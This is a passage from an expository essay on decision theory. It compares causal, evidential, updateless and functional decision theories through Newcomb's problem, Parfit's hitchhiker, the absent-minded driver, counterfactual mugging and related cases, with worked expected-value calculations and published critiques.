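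The seller can profit even from a careful buyer if he predicts the buyer's choice slightly better than chance. If he is right 55% of the time, he can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. CDT still assigns one of them a net value of $0.05 or more, and Rose loses about $0.055 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against people. If the buyer is a deterministic program, anyone who has its code can predict its choice perfectly.

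Rose could choose a box by tossing a coin, and she would make a profit if the seller still filled at least one box. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin, since that can't be worth more than buying the better of the two boxes. The seller can also empty both boxes if he sees her toss a coin. CDT then recommends against tossing it, which leaves her with the original offer. Without a coin, ratifiability doesn't help her either, because none of her three options is ratifiable. If she is sure she will buy one box, the other looks better, and if she is sure she will buy neither, buying one looks better because both probably contain $3.

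A causalist can use that last fact to defend CDT. A person who declines probably walks away from two full boxes, so she too has passed up a profit. Lewis makes the same argument about one-boxers, but it is less persuasive here because Rose could have kept her dollar, whereas his two-boxers never had the chance to win the million. Rose also agrees with her critics as soon as she has paid, because she then realizes that her box is probably empty.

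Causalists can resist the Monday version separately. On a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as common, a sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is, so a bad total does not show that the sequence was irrational. They can also point out that CDT changes its advice in Newcomb's problem, from committing to one box before the prediction to taking both afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the agent in Newcomb's problem loses her influence over the prediction in between, whereas nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. Rose would avoid the fee if she followed on Tuesday whatever plan looked best on Monday, but this would not help her with the single offer.

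One repair handles both versions and still lets the agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Rose could use a set of probabilities, some on which box 1 is probably empty and others on which box 2 is, and apply the maxmin rule. Each box is then a bad purchase under some probability in the set, so she buys neither. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard their case as "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, and maxmin departs substantially from orthodox CDT. A causalist who keeps to a single probability has to accept the expected loss or find a reason to ignore such sellers.

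### Correlated equilibrium

The links between players' choices discussed so far come from prediction or similarity, but players can also create one by agreeing to act on a signal. Aumann's correlated equilibrium, which he connected with Bayesian rationality in a 1987 paper, describes when following such a signal is rational.

Suppose Rose and Bill drive towards a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and each can wait or go. Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken.

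| | Other waits | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Go** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one driver goes and the other waits. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver waits with probability 2/3, which makes going and waiting each worth 14/3, or about 4.67.

Now suppose a device picks one of three combinations with equal probability: both wait, only Rose goes, or only Bill goes. It tells each driver only their own part. If it tells Rose to go, she knows that Bill is waiting, so going gives her 7 instead of 6. If it tells her to wait, Bill is equally likely to be waiting or going, so waiting is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4, while going is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and each gets (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average. They do better than in the mixed equilibrium because they never both go.

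The condition on each driver is a form of ratifiability. Rose's instruction to wait is evidence about what Bill will do, and waiting must be her best act given that evidence. Skyrms observed that Aumann's argument uses ratifiability without naming it. Suppose Rose knows that she will receive some private information and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Waiting is then best on every piece of information that would lead her to wait, so it is also best given only that she waits. She can therefore be sure in advance that her act will be ratifiable. If this is true of both players and they start with the same probabilities, they are in a correlated equilibrium. If they also already know what they will do, they are in a Nash equilibrium.

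A signal can't produce cooperation in the running game, because defecting dominates there.

### Dependency equilibria

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed a concept in the 2000s that does allow cooperation there. Like Aumann's, it applies to a joint probability distribution over what the players do. Let a be an act that Rose might perform under this distribution, a′ any alternative, and b Bill's act. The sums run over Bill's possible acts:

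Correlated equilibrium: Σ P(b | a) × U(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a) × U(a′, b)

Dependency equilibrium: Σ P(b | a) × U(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) × U(a′, b)

The only difference is what the second probability is conditional on. When Rose considers switching from a to a′, Aumann evaluates a′ using her credences about Bill conditional on a, whereas Spohn uses her credences conditional on a′. For Spohn, Rose's switch therefore counts as evidence about Bill, as it does under EDT.

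One distribution for the running game has both players cooperating with probability 3/8, both defecting with probability 3/8, and each lone defection with probability 1/8. Given either act by Rose, Bill does the same with probability 3/4, so cooperating is worth 3/4 × 2 = 1.5 to her. In Aumann's test, she compares this with defecting while Bill still cooperates with probability 3/4. Defecting is then worth 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 1 = 2.5, so the distribution fails. In Spohn's test, Bill cooperates with probability only 1/4 if she defects. Defecting is then worth 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5, the same as cooperating, so the distribution passes.

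Mutual cooperation with certainty can also be a dependency equilibrium. Rose then has probability 0 of defecting, so the usual formula doesn't define her credence about Bill's action given that she defects. Spohn defines it as the limit of that conditional credence as the probability of defection approaches 0. Cooperating is worth 2 to Rose, and defecting is worth no more than that if the probability that Bill cooperates given that she defects is at most 1/2. Every Nash equilibrium, including mutual defection, is also a dependency equilibrium.

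Spohn considers this compatible with causal reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his 2012 causal model of Newcomb's problem, which separates making a decision from carrying it out. Using this model, he argues that CDT recommends taking one box. Causalists who reject the model will say that Rose's switch does not change Bill's act, and will prefer Aumann's condition. Those who accept Spohn's condition still need a reason to think that Rose's and Bill's choices depend on each other. The definition tests whether a given dependence would support cooperation, but two strangers in separate rooms may have no such dependence.

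## Should an agent evaluate single acts or whole policies?

Even two strangers' choices become linked if one can tell what the other will do later. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver there stops, and he offers her a large reward for taking him home, which he would have to pay after they arrived. But he cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will only cost him money, so he knows he won't pay. The driver can tell this too, and leaves him there.

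He can't escape by deciding now to keep his promise because, as Parfit points out, nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do.

Later versions have higher stakes. Suppose Rose will die if nobody drives her to the city, she values her life at $1,000,000, and the ride costs $1,000. According to an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, followers of both CDT and EDT die in the desert. Once Rose is in the city, refusing to pay can't put her back in the desert and isn't evidence that she is still there, so both theories tell her to keep the money. The driver knows this and therefore doesn't give her a ride.

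The driver doesn't have to be a perfect judge of character. If she judges correctly with probability p, being someone who would pay is worth 999,000p to Rose, and being someone who would refuse is worth 1,000,000(1 − p). Paying is the better policy if p is above about 0.50025, even though it is the worse act once Rose reaches the city.

### Binding, resolving and accepting the loss

Rose could bind herself by signing a contract in the desert that fines her $2,000 for not paying. Paying would then be the better act in the city, so both theories would recommend it, and they also recommend signing. This requires no change to either theory, but somebody has to enforce the contract, and Rose may have no such person at hand when she meets the driver.

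Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that some agents don't need the contract. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and carries it out because it is the plan, even if another act would look better to someone who reached that point with no history. If Rose is resolute, she pays without a contract and avoids its cost.

David Gauthier reached a similar view by evaluating dispositions in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. His "constrained maximizer" cooperates with players it takes to be constrained maximizers and defects against everyone else. Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers, two of them recognize each other 80% of the time, and one of them mistakes an ordinary maximizer for a constrained one 20% of the time. In the running game, constrained maximizers then average 1.3 and ordinary maximizers 1.2. If only a quarter are constrained maximizers, the averages are 1.05 and 1.1,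 so the disposition does better only when enough others share it and can be recognized.

Gauthier held that if a disposition is rational to have, acting on it is rational too. Parfit denies this. In his counterexample, an armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily crazy, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but he then begs the robber to go on torturing him, which is irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality", and he would say the same of a hitchhiker who makes himself trustworthy and then pays. The example shows that a motive worth acquiring can lead to irrational acts. It is less clear that it applies to Rose, who can understand her reason for paying and isn't out of her mind when she pays.

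The remaining option is to choose act by act and accept the loss. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, defends this option for a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. He argues that a person who can see the million should still take both boxes, since she is guaranteed $1,000 more that way. He grants that almost everyone who takes one box gets the million and that most people who take both leave with $1,000. On this view, the hitchhiker is unlucky to have met a driver who punishes rational people. The drawback is that a rational agent in the desert would wish to be less rational, and would pay to become so.

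### The absent-minded driver

Between making her plan and carrying it out, Rose learns that she has been rescued. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) devised a case in which the agent learns nothing he didn't expect but still seems to have a reason to abandon his plan.

A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another. He therefore has to choose a single probability c of continuing, which will apply at both exits:

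EU(c) = (1 − c) × 0 + c(1 − c) × 4 + c² × 1 = 4c − 3c²

This is highest, at 4/3, when c is 2/3. He would get 1 by always continuing, 0 by always exiting, and 1.25 by tossing a fair coin at each exit.

Now he reaches an exit. Over many such trips he would reach the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so his credence that this is the first is 3/5. If it is, using c from here on is worth 4c − 3c². If it is the second, it is worth 4(1 − c) + c, or 4 − 3c. So:

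Value of c at an exit = 3/5 × (4c − 3c²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3c)

Keeping to the plan is worth 1.6 by this formula, while changing c to 1/3 is worth 1.8. Yet a driver who used 1/3 at every exit would average only 1. If he keeps adjusting his credences to fit each new policy and recalculating, c settles at 4/9. That policy is worth about 1.19, less than the plan he made in the bar.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations in the bar and on the road do differ, but without any inconsistency. Their argument is that a driver at one exit controls what he does there and not what he does at the other. The formula above lets him change both at once. If he instead assumes that he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, the values are:

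Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The two acts tie, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

In their response, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein ask why the driver should treat changing his mind at one exit as no evidence about what he will do at the next, where his circumstances will be identical. This is the same dispute as the one between CDT and EDT, with the driver's later self in place of the twin.

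The reply by Aumann and his colleagues also depends on the driver's ability to randomize. If he can't, the best plan is to always continue. When he follows that plan and reaches an exit, he gives each location a credence of 1/2, so exiting is worth 2 and continuing 1. But if he expects to exit whenever he can, he must be at the first exit, and continuing will get him home. As in Death in Damascus, neither act looks best once he expects to perform it. Wei Dai makes this point in his 2009 post on the absent-minded driver, and adds that in other problems their test can approve several policies when only one is best ex ante. A forgetful agent's earlier and later selves can be stuck in a bad equilibrium, like two hunters in a stag hunt who both hunt hare.

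### Beliefs about where one is

The driver's credence of 3/5 is a self-locating belief, a belief about where or when the believer is. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion paper by Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), shows how such beliefs can matter. A passenger's car has an even chance of leaving the highway at each of two exits. A $30 lottery ticket pays $100 if the car passes both. At the start the ticket is worth $25, so he should refuse it. But if he is offered one at every exit he reaches and can't tell the exits apart, buying every time earns him $5 on average, because a ticket is worth $50 at the second exit. His credences about which exit he is at should reflect how often he will be at each.

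Philosophers call this way of assigning credences "thirding", after the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, a sleeper wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the earlier waking. Thirders say that on waking she should give heads a credence of 1/3, because a third of such wakings follow heads. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that if an agent has such credences and changes only its present act, it never has a reason to depart from an ex ante optimal policy.

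Their proof covers agents who face the same choice more than once. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) extended it to predictors and twins. Like Neal, they use the idea that someone facing Newcomb's problem might be the predictor's simulation. Suppose the predictor is right 75% of the time because it simulates the chooser half the time and otherwise fills Box 2 at random. Thirding gives the chooser a credence of 1/3 that she is the simulation. Under CDT, taking only Box 2 is then worth about $332,700 more than taking both boxes (1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000).

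The method can handle less direct kinds of dependence. Suppose that if Rose cooperates with probability x, Bill cooperates with probability F(x):

F(x) = 1/6 + 2x² − (4/3)x³

Cooper and colleagues show that Bill would behave exactly this way if he ran three simulations of Rose, then copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. In the running game, Rose's best policy ex ante is to cooperate with probability about 0.85, which is worth 1.74 to her.

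Under CDT with thirding, she has credence 1/4 that she is the real Rose and 3/4 that she is a simulation. If she is real, cooperating lowers the payoff by 1. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two disagree, and at this value of x, cooperating raises the payoff by 1/3 on average. The expected loss and gain are both 1/4, so CDT permits her to follow the best policy. It also permits her always to defect, which is worth only 1.33, because one cooperating simulation can't change the majority when the other two defect. The result therefore shows that CDT allows the ex ante optimal policy, but doesn't ensure that the agent will choose it.

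Cooper and colleagues proved that suitable self-locating beliefs exist whenever F is differentiable, meaning that its graph has a slope at every point. If F is merely continuous, a series of simulation models can approximate it. Their approach can fail if F jumps, as it does with Nozick's being, which fills Box 2 for someone certain to take only that box but not for someone who tosses a coin. For some problems with jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs makes CDT permit the best policy.

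A causalist also has to accept some strange premises. Rose must take seriously that she may be part of Bill's reasoning, and if she is a simulation, she must care what the real Rose gets. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does, whether or not it is a simulation. Someone who finds this far-fetched will probably prefer to evaluate the policy directly.

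### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker who would pay gets to the city alive as a result. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a case without this benefit.

An honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks Rose for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, provided it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Rose learns of this arrangement only after the coin has landed tails. She will never meet the predictor again, and paying will have no other effects.

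Before the coin toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But Rose knows that the coin landed tails, so paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, although before the toss both would have recommended agreeing to the deal.

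One reader of Nesov's post compared the problem to an everyday case. A neighbor spends $100 to buy you one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery, picks the losing one, and asks you to repay him. A second reader answered that you would still owe him the $100. Others objected that people have continuing relationships with their neighbors, and that the neighbor might have handed over the prize whether or not he expected to be repaid. The case for paying the predictor cannot rely on a continuing relationship or on that kind of generosity.

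Gauthier's later work suggests a way to separate the mugging from the hitchhiker's problem. In the 1990s he narrowed his view, holding that an agent should carry out a plan only if she still expects to do better than if she had never adopted it. Rose's plan to pay passes this test in the city, where she is alive and $1,000 poorer, but fails it after the coin lands tails, because without the plan she would still have the $100.

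### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) pays in both cases. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, introduced it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He imagines an AI that knows its own program, S, and receives an input, X, containing all its memories and observations. An ordinary agent would use X to update its credences about the world and then pick an act, but Wei Dai's agent keeps its initial credences. It describes possible worlds as programs, some of which run S or something equivalent, and considers how all these worlds would turn out for each output S could give in response to X.

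In the mugging, S runs in two places. In the tails world its output determines whether the agent hands over $100, and in the heads world the predictor works out what that output would have been. Paying loses $100 in the tails world and gains $10,000 in the heads world, and the agent weights both worlds at 1/2 even after seeing tails. If the absent-minded driver followed UDT, he would continue with probability 2/3 and would not need a credence about which exit he had reached.

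An agent that never updates can still learn, as an example from Wei Dai shows. Somebody draws balls one by one from an urn containing five red and five white, and before each draw the agent must state the probability that the ball will be red. Its score rewards accurate probabilities. The best policy is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, so after one red ball the agent will say 4/9, as it would if it had updated. Its answer after a red ball has no effect in worlds where the first ball was white, so the weight it gives those worlds doesn't matter.

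### Two copies with different numbers

In the 2009 version of updateless decision theory, an agent chose an output for one input at a time. In 2010 Wei Dai found a problem this method could not solve. A predictor copies an agent and tells one copy it is number 1 and the other it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. If they choose different letters, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing.

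Suppose copy 1 considers choosing A. It might conclude that copy 2, which runs the same program, would also choose A. By symmetry, copy 2 would choose B if copy 1 did, so both options appear worth nothing. Alternatively, copy 1 might conclude that copy 2 would choose the other letter. Then A and B both appear worth $10, and copy 1 may as well pick A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and also pick A. Under either assumption, copy 1 has no reason to prefer the letter that would differ from copy 2's.

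If the agent compares whole policies instead, it has four to consider:

| Policy | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| A if 1, B if 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B if 1, A if 2 | B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. Since both copies run the same program, they break the tie in the same way, and each then looks up the act for its own number. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as a formula. For every policy f, the agent calculates

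EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here E is a possible history of the world, M(f, E) is the probability the agent assigns to that history if it implements f, and the sum runs over all histories. The agent finds the policy with the highest value before it looks at its input, then follows that policy.

The solution relies on a shared tie-breaking rule. Two agents with different programs might settle on different rows of the table, and they would then need a focal point, such as matching 1 with A and 2 with B because that follows the usual order. The calculation can also become enormous. Ten yes-or-no observations give 1,024 possible inputs, and even with only two acts to choose between for each input, there are 2 to the power of 1,024 policies. Savage called it ridiculous to plan one's whole life this way, and an actual agent would need some shortcut to find good policies.

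### Should an agent use what it has learned?

The main objection to UDT is that Rose knows the coin landed tails, yet half of the $4,950 calculation is about what happens on heads. It seems perverse to give away $100 because of an outcome she knows did not occur. A defender can say that she isn't ignoring the coin, since her policy is to pay on tails and accept money on heads. But the objection is about how much weight she gives each world, and she does ignore the coin when she decides that.

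The absent-minded driver supports UDT more strongly than the mugging does. Piccione and Rubinstein appeal to a minimal principle of rationality that someone who has chosen the best plan needn't reconsider it unless his information or preferences change. The driver was certain in the bar that he would reach an exit, so he learns nothing new when he reaches one. The principle doesn't cover Rose, because she has learned how the coin landed.

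Defenders sometimes use a symmetric version of the mugging. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks Rose for $100, and pays her $10,000 if she would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who would pay either way always gain $9,900, and people who would refuse either way always get nothing. An agent who cares about what she would have done in the other case is therefore better off however the coin lands. The objector can accept this and still refuse to pay in Nesov's version, because in the symmetric version Rose receives the $10,000 in the actual world.

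Another reply drops the claim that paying is Rose's best choice from her current position. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats the disputed verdicts as cooperation with one's past self, and argues that they then look much less strange. Rose would pay for roughly the same reason people keep promises. But in Nesov's story she never made a promise, or even heard of the deal before the toss, so she would be keeping an agreement her past self would have made if asked.

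That raises the question of which past self, or which starting credences, she should consult. If she once had reason to think the coin was heavily weighted towards tails, the policy of paying was worth adopting only if her credence in heads was above about 1%. Her credences about predictors matter too. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a rival who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the first predictor. If Rose initially expects to meet exactly one of the two, she should adopt the policy of paying only if her credence in meeting the rival is below about 33%. Once she meets the first predictor, she knows which one she has met, but an agent that never updates must still give the rival its original weight. A defender on the same page replied that a third predictor, who rewards paying, is about as likely as the rival, so the two cancel out. This is plausible, but it makes Rose's decision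 depend on how she weighs beings she has no reason to believe in.

Moving the starting point earlier can also change the advice. Cooper and colleagues note that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem relied on the chooser's DNA at birth, a CDT follower who made her plan at any time after birth would still plan to take both boxes. To plan on taking one box, she would have to choose from a point of view she never had.

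The predictor could also replace the coin with a fact of arithmetic, such as whether a very distant digit of π is even. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit may reasonably give each answer a credence of 1/2, so the policy of paying looks as good as before. For an agent that starts out knowing all of arithmetic, only one answer is possible, so a policy of paying if asked either certainly loses $100 or certainly gains $10,000, depending on the digit. UDT therefore needs a rule for how much mathematics the agent should take as given when it chooses its policy. Wei Dai's 2009 post assumes a "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities, and describes building one as an open problem.

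## What changes if a choice is treated as the output of a shared procedure?

An agent that follows UDT works out what would happen everywhere its program runs. Functional decision theory (FDT) develops this idea into a rival to CDT and EDT. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the fullest statement of the theory. In FDT, a decision is the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes in an agent's beliefs and goals and returns an act. The agent chooses as if she were setting that output everywhere the function runs and everywhere someone predicts what it will return.

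### Subjunctive dependence

Suppose two calculators both add 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function.

The link between the calculators' outputs doesn't require a common cause, though they probably have one somewhere in the history of engineering. Humans and aliens who had never met could both discover arithmetic, and their calculators would still agree. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of this link. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, a different output would have led to a different note. Coincidences don't count as links. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed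 the colour of the one in Tokyo.

If Bill is Rose's exact copy, he computes the same function as she does. A predictor may be nothing like her, but if it has an accurate model of her reasoning, its prediction also depends on that function. The lesion in the smoking case does not contain a model of anyone's reasoning and is only statistically correlated with smoking, so under FDT Susan should disregard the correlation and smoke.

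### The rule

FDT: choose the act a with the highest E(U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E is expected value and U is utility, as before. P is the agent's probabilities, and x is what she has observed. G is a diagram showing which physical events and function outputs depend on which others. FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in that diagram for the theory's output given these inputs. The "do" marks an intervention that sets this variable to a, whereas CDT intervenes on the agent's physical act.

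The formula refers to itself, but this isn't a problem because a program can contain a description of itself without having computed its output.

Suppose Rose follows FDT in Newcomb's problem, and the being predicts with 99% accuracy by modelling her. She first sets her procedure's output to taking only Box 2. The being's model has probably given the same answer, so Box 2 has a 99% chance of being full:

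EU(Box 2 only) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

She then sets the output to taking both boxes, which leaves a 1% chance that Box 2 is full:

EU(both) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes only Box 2. She knows which theory she follows, so she can be 99% sure that the million is there, but that doesn't give her a reason to take the extra $1,000 as well. To imagine taking both boxes, she has to imagine her procedure returning a different answer, and in that case Box 2 is probably empty.

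In the running example, where she plays against her exact copy, she gets 2 if the shared procedure outputs "cooperate" and 1 if it outputs "defect", so she cooperates. EDT yields the same numbers in both problems, but by treating her act as evidence.

Causalists will object that taking both boxes still dominates. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that dominance depends on what one holds fixed. They compare changing Rose's act while holding the prediction fixed to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 even though the sum is still 7336. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report he later published, Schwarz denies that CDT requires anything so strange. A causalist who asks what would happen if Rose took one box imagines that Rose's decision procedure also returns "one box" while the contents of the boxes stay the same. This is possible if the predictor can make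 mistakes.

### Where the three theories disagree

The table compares the theories on problems from earlier sections. It assumes that each predictor works by modelling the agent and that EDT cannot use a tickle defence.

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | Box 2 only | Box 2 only |
| Twin Prisoner's Dilemma | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Transparent boxes, both full | both boxes | both boxes | Box 2 only |
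| Hitchhiker, once in the city | refuse | refuse | pay |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | abstain | smoke |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pay | refuse |
| Death in Damascus, if travel costs something | no stable choice | stay | stay |

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presents the last case as an advantage of FDT. Death's appointment book depends on the man's procedure, so he is equally likely to die in either city, and staying where he is saves him the cost of travel.

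The transparent boxes show how FDT handles observations. Suppose the predictor fills Box 2 if it expects Rose to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full, and she now sees both full. Under CDT or EDT she would update her probabilities and take everything. Under FDT she keeps the original probabilities and uses the observation only to determine which variable she sets, which is her procedure's output for the input "full". If that output is to take one box, she gets the million 99% of the time and otherwise sees Box 2 empty and takes the $1,000, for an average of $990,010. If the output is to take both, the average is $11,000, so she leaves the $1,000 even though she can see the million.

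Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the smoking lesion is "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. In one of their replacements, an agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray reverses her choice, and she then needs a $1,000 medical check-up. If she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her, so under EDT she should take the $1. Under FDT and CDT, she should disregard that sign and take the $100. The example assumes that she already has the odd habit of taking the $1, but EDT gives her no reason to break it.

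### Three theories on one diagram

In MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, the three theories become three operations on the same diagram. Each variable has a second variable behind it, which stands for the rule that produces it. For Newcomb's problem, the arrows that matter are:

Rose's rule → her act → her payoff

Rose's rule → the prediction → her payoff

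Let D be her act, R her rule, O what she observes and U her payoff:

EDT: E(U | D = d, O = o)

CDT: E(U | do(D = d), O = o)

FDT: E(U | do(R = r))

Under EDT, Rose's act is evidence about her rule, which is evidence about the prediction. Under CDT, intervening on the act cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act gives her no evidence about the prediction. Under FDT, she intervenes on the rule, which affects both her act and the prediction. FDT also leaves out O, so seeing a full box doesn't stop her from counting her rule's effect on the prediction.

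Analyzing the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies also requires deciding what it means to change a rule. Suppose Rose and Bill run the same source code. Changing Rose's rule could mean altering the program on her own machine, which leaves Bill's unchanged, or altering what the code does wherever it runs, which changes both. MacDermott and colleagues call these physical and logical causation, respectively, and FDT uses the logical kind.

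Their taxonomy asks whether a theory conditions, intervenes physically or intervenes logically, and whether it updates on observations. This makes six theories. Besides the three already described, there are:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT with updating | Box 2 only | both boxes | cooperate |
| EDT without updating | Box 2 only | Box 2 only | cooperate |
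| CDT without updating | Box 2 only | Box 2 only | defect |

So an agent can leave the $1,000 in the transparent case without believing in logical causation, as long as she evaluates rules and doesn't update. She needs something more to cooperate with her twin, and either a belief in logical causation or EDT's use of evidence is enough.

MacDermott and colleagues think EDT without updating is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. This version of EDT requires only statistics about how agents with different rules have fared. To use FDT, Rose has to know how the world would differ if her code did something else everywhere, and they say nobody can yet explain how she could find this out, even in principle.

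### Acting against what one can see

FDT has drawn its sharpest objections because it does not update on observations. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) gives this case. Rose has to take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in Left if a simulation of Rose took Right, and put nothing in either box if the simulation took Left. The predictor's error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note saying that she expected Rose to take Right. Rose is the last person in the universe, so her choice will not affect how anyone treats her later.

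FDT recommends Left. An agent whose procedure returns "Left" will almost never meet a bomb, while one whose procedure returns "Right" will almost always pay. Ex ante, Left is the better policy unless avoiding death by the bomb is worth more than $100 trillion trillion to her. But Rose can see the bomb, and MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must tell an agent who is certain of every outcome to choose the best one, a principle FDT violates.

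Abram Demski, who works on decision theory, replied that a decision problem must include some account of how agents get into it. The problem's own probabilities imply that, across everyone the predictor tests, people who would take Left do far better. MacAskill had already objected to judging choices by earlier probabilities. In his example, Rose used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches but has since found that she prefers hummus, so she should obviously order hummus. Demski answered that the policy "order whichever I turn out to like" was also best by her earlier probabilities. That answer resolves the sandwich case, but in the bomb case the policy that was best beforehand kills the person choosing.

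A commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that the case doesn't specify what the simulated Rose saw. If she saw no bomb, she would have taken Left for free. If the real Rose then sees a bomb, she knows the predictor has made its rare mistake, and even an updateless theory lets her take Right. The objection works only if the simulated Rose also saw a bomb.

In a less exotic example from Schwarz, a man can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, just once. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, so people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Under FDT, he should refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, because the man can no longer avoid being blackmailed. Schwarz also admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

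### Does FDT do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory (FDT) mainly by its results. They argue that its followers usually get the million dollars in Newcomb's problem and the ride out of the desert in Parfit's hitchhiker, and that anyone would be glad to hear their daughter had adopted it. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world she lives in, and that he would hope she followed another theory if people burned followers of FDT at the stake.

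Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair because the agent is punished for how it decides, whereas the being in Newcomb's problem responds only to the act it predicts. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in it. Schwarz thinks this standard favours FDT from the start, because under CDT the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control.

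He also offers a case in which nobody is trying to punish anyone. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, while a follower of CDT in his place would not have them and would be happier.

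*Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* quotes a reply from Heighn, a defender of FDT, that the comparison is unfair because the example makes the father a follower of FDT. A follower of CDT whose father also followed CDT would probably never have been born. Assuming that father and son follow the same theory treats the two theories equally, but it doesn't help the man who already exists and is choosing misery. As in Newcomb's problem, how well each theory scores depends on which agents are compared.

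Both critics suggest ways to get cooperative agents without FDT. MacAskill would apply CDT to character as well as to acts. Defecting may then be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Schwarz would change what agents want. If Rose cares about her twin Bill's payoff as much as her own, cooperating is worth 4 to her when he cooperates and 3 when he defects, while defecting is worth 3 and 2. Cooperating is then the dominant act, so CDT recommends it. But this is a different game, since the twins in the original care only about themselves.

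### What if the procedure had returned something else?

If Rose's procedure returns "cooperate" for a certain input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. To evaluate defecting, she has to ask what would happen if a mathematical falsehood were true. Philosophers call such questions counterpossibles, and the ones FDT relies on are usually called logical counterfactuals.

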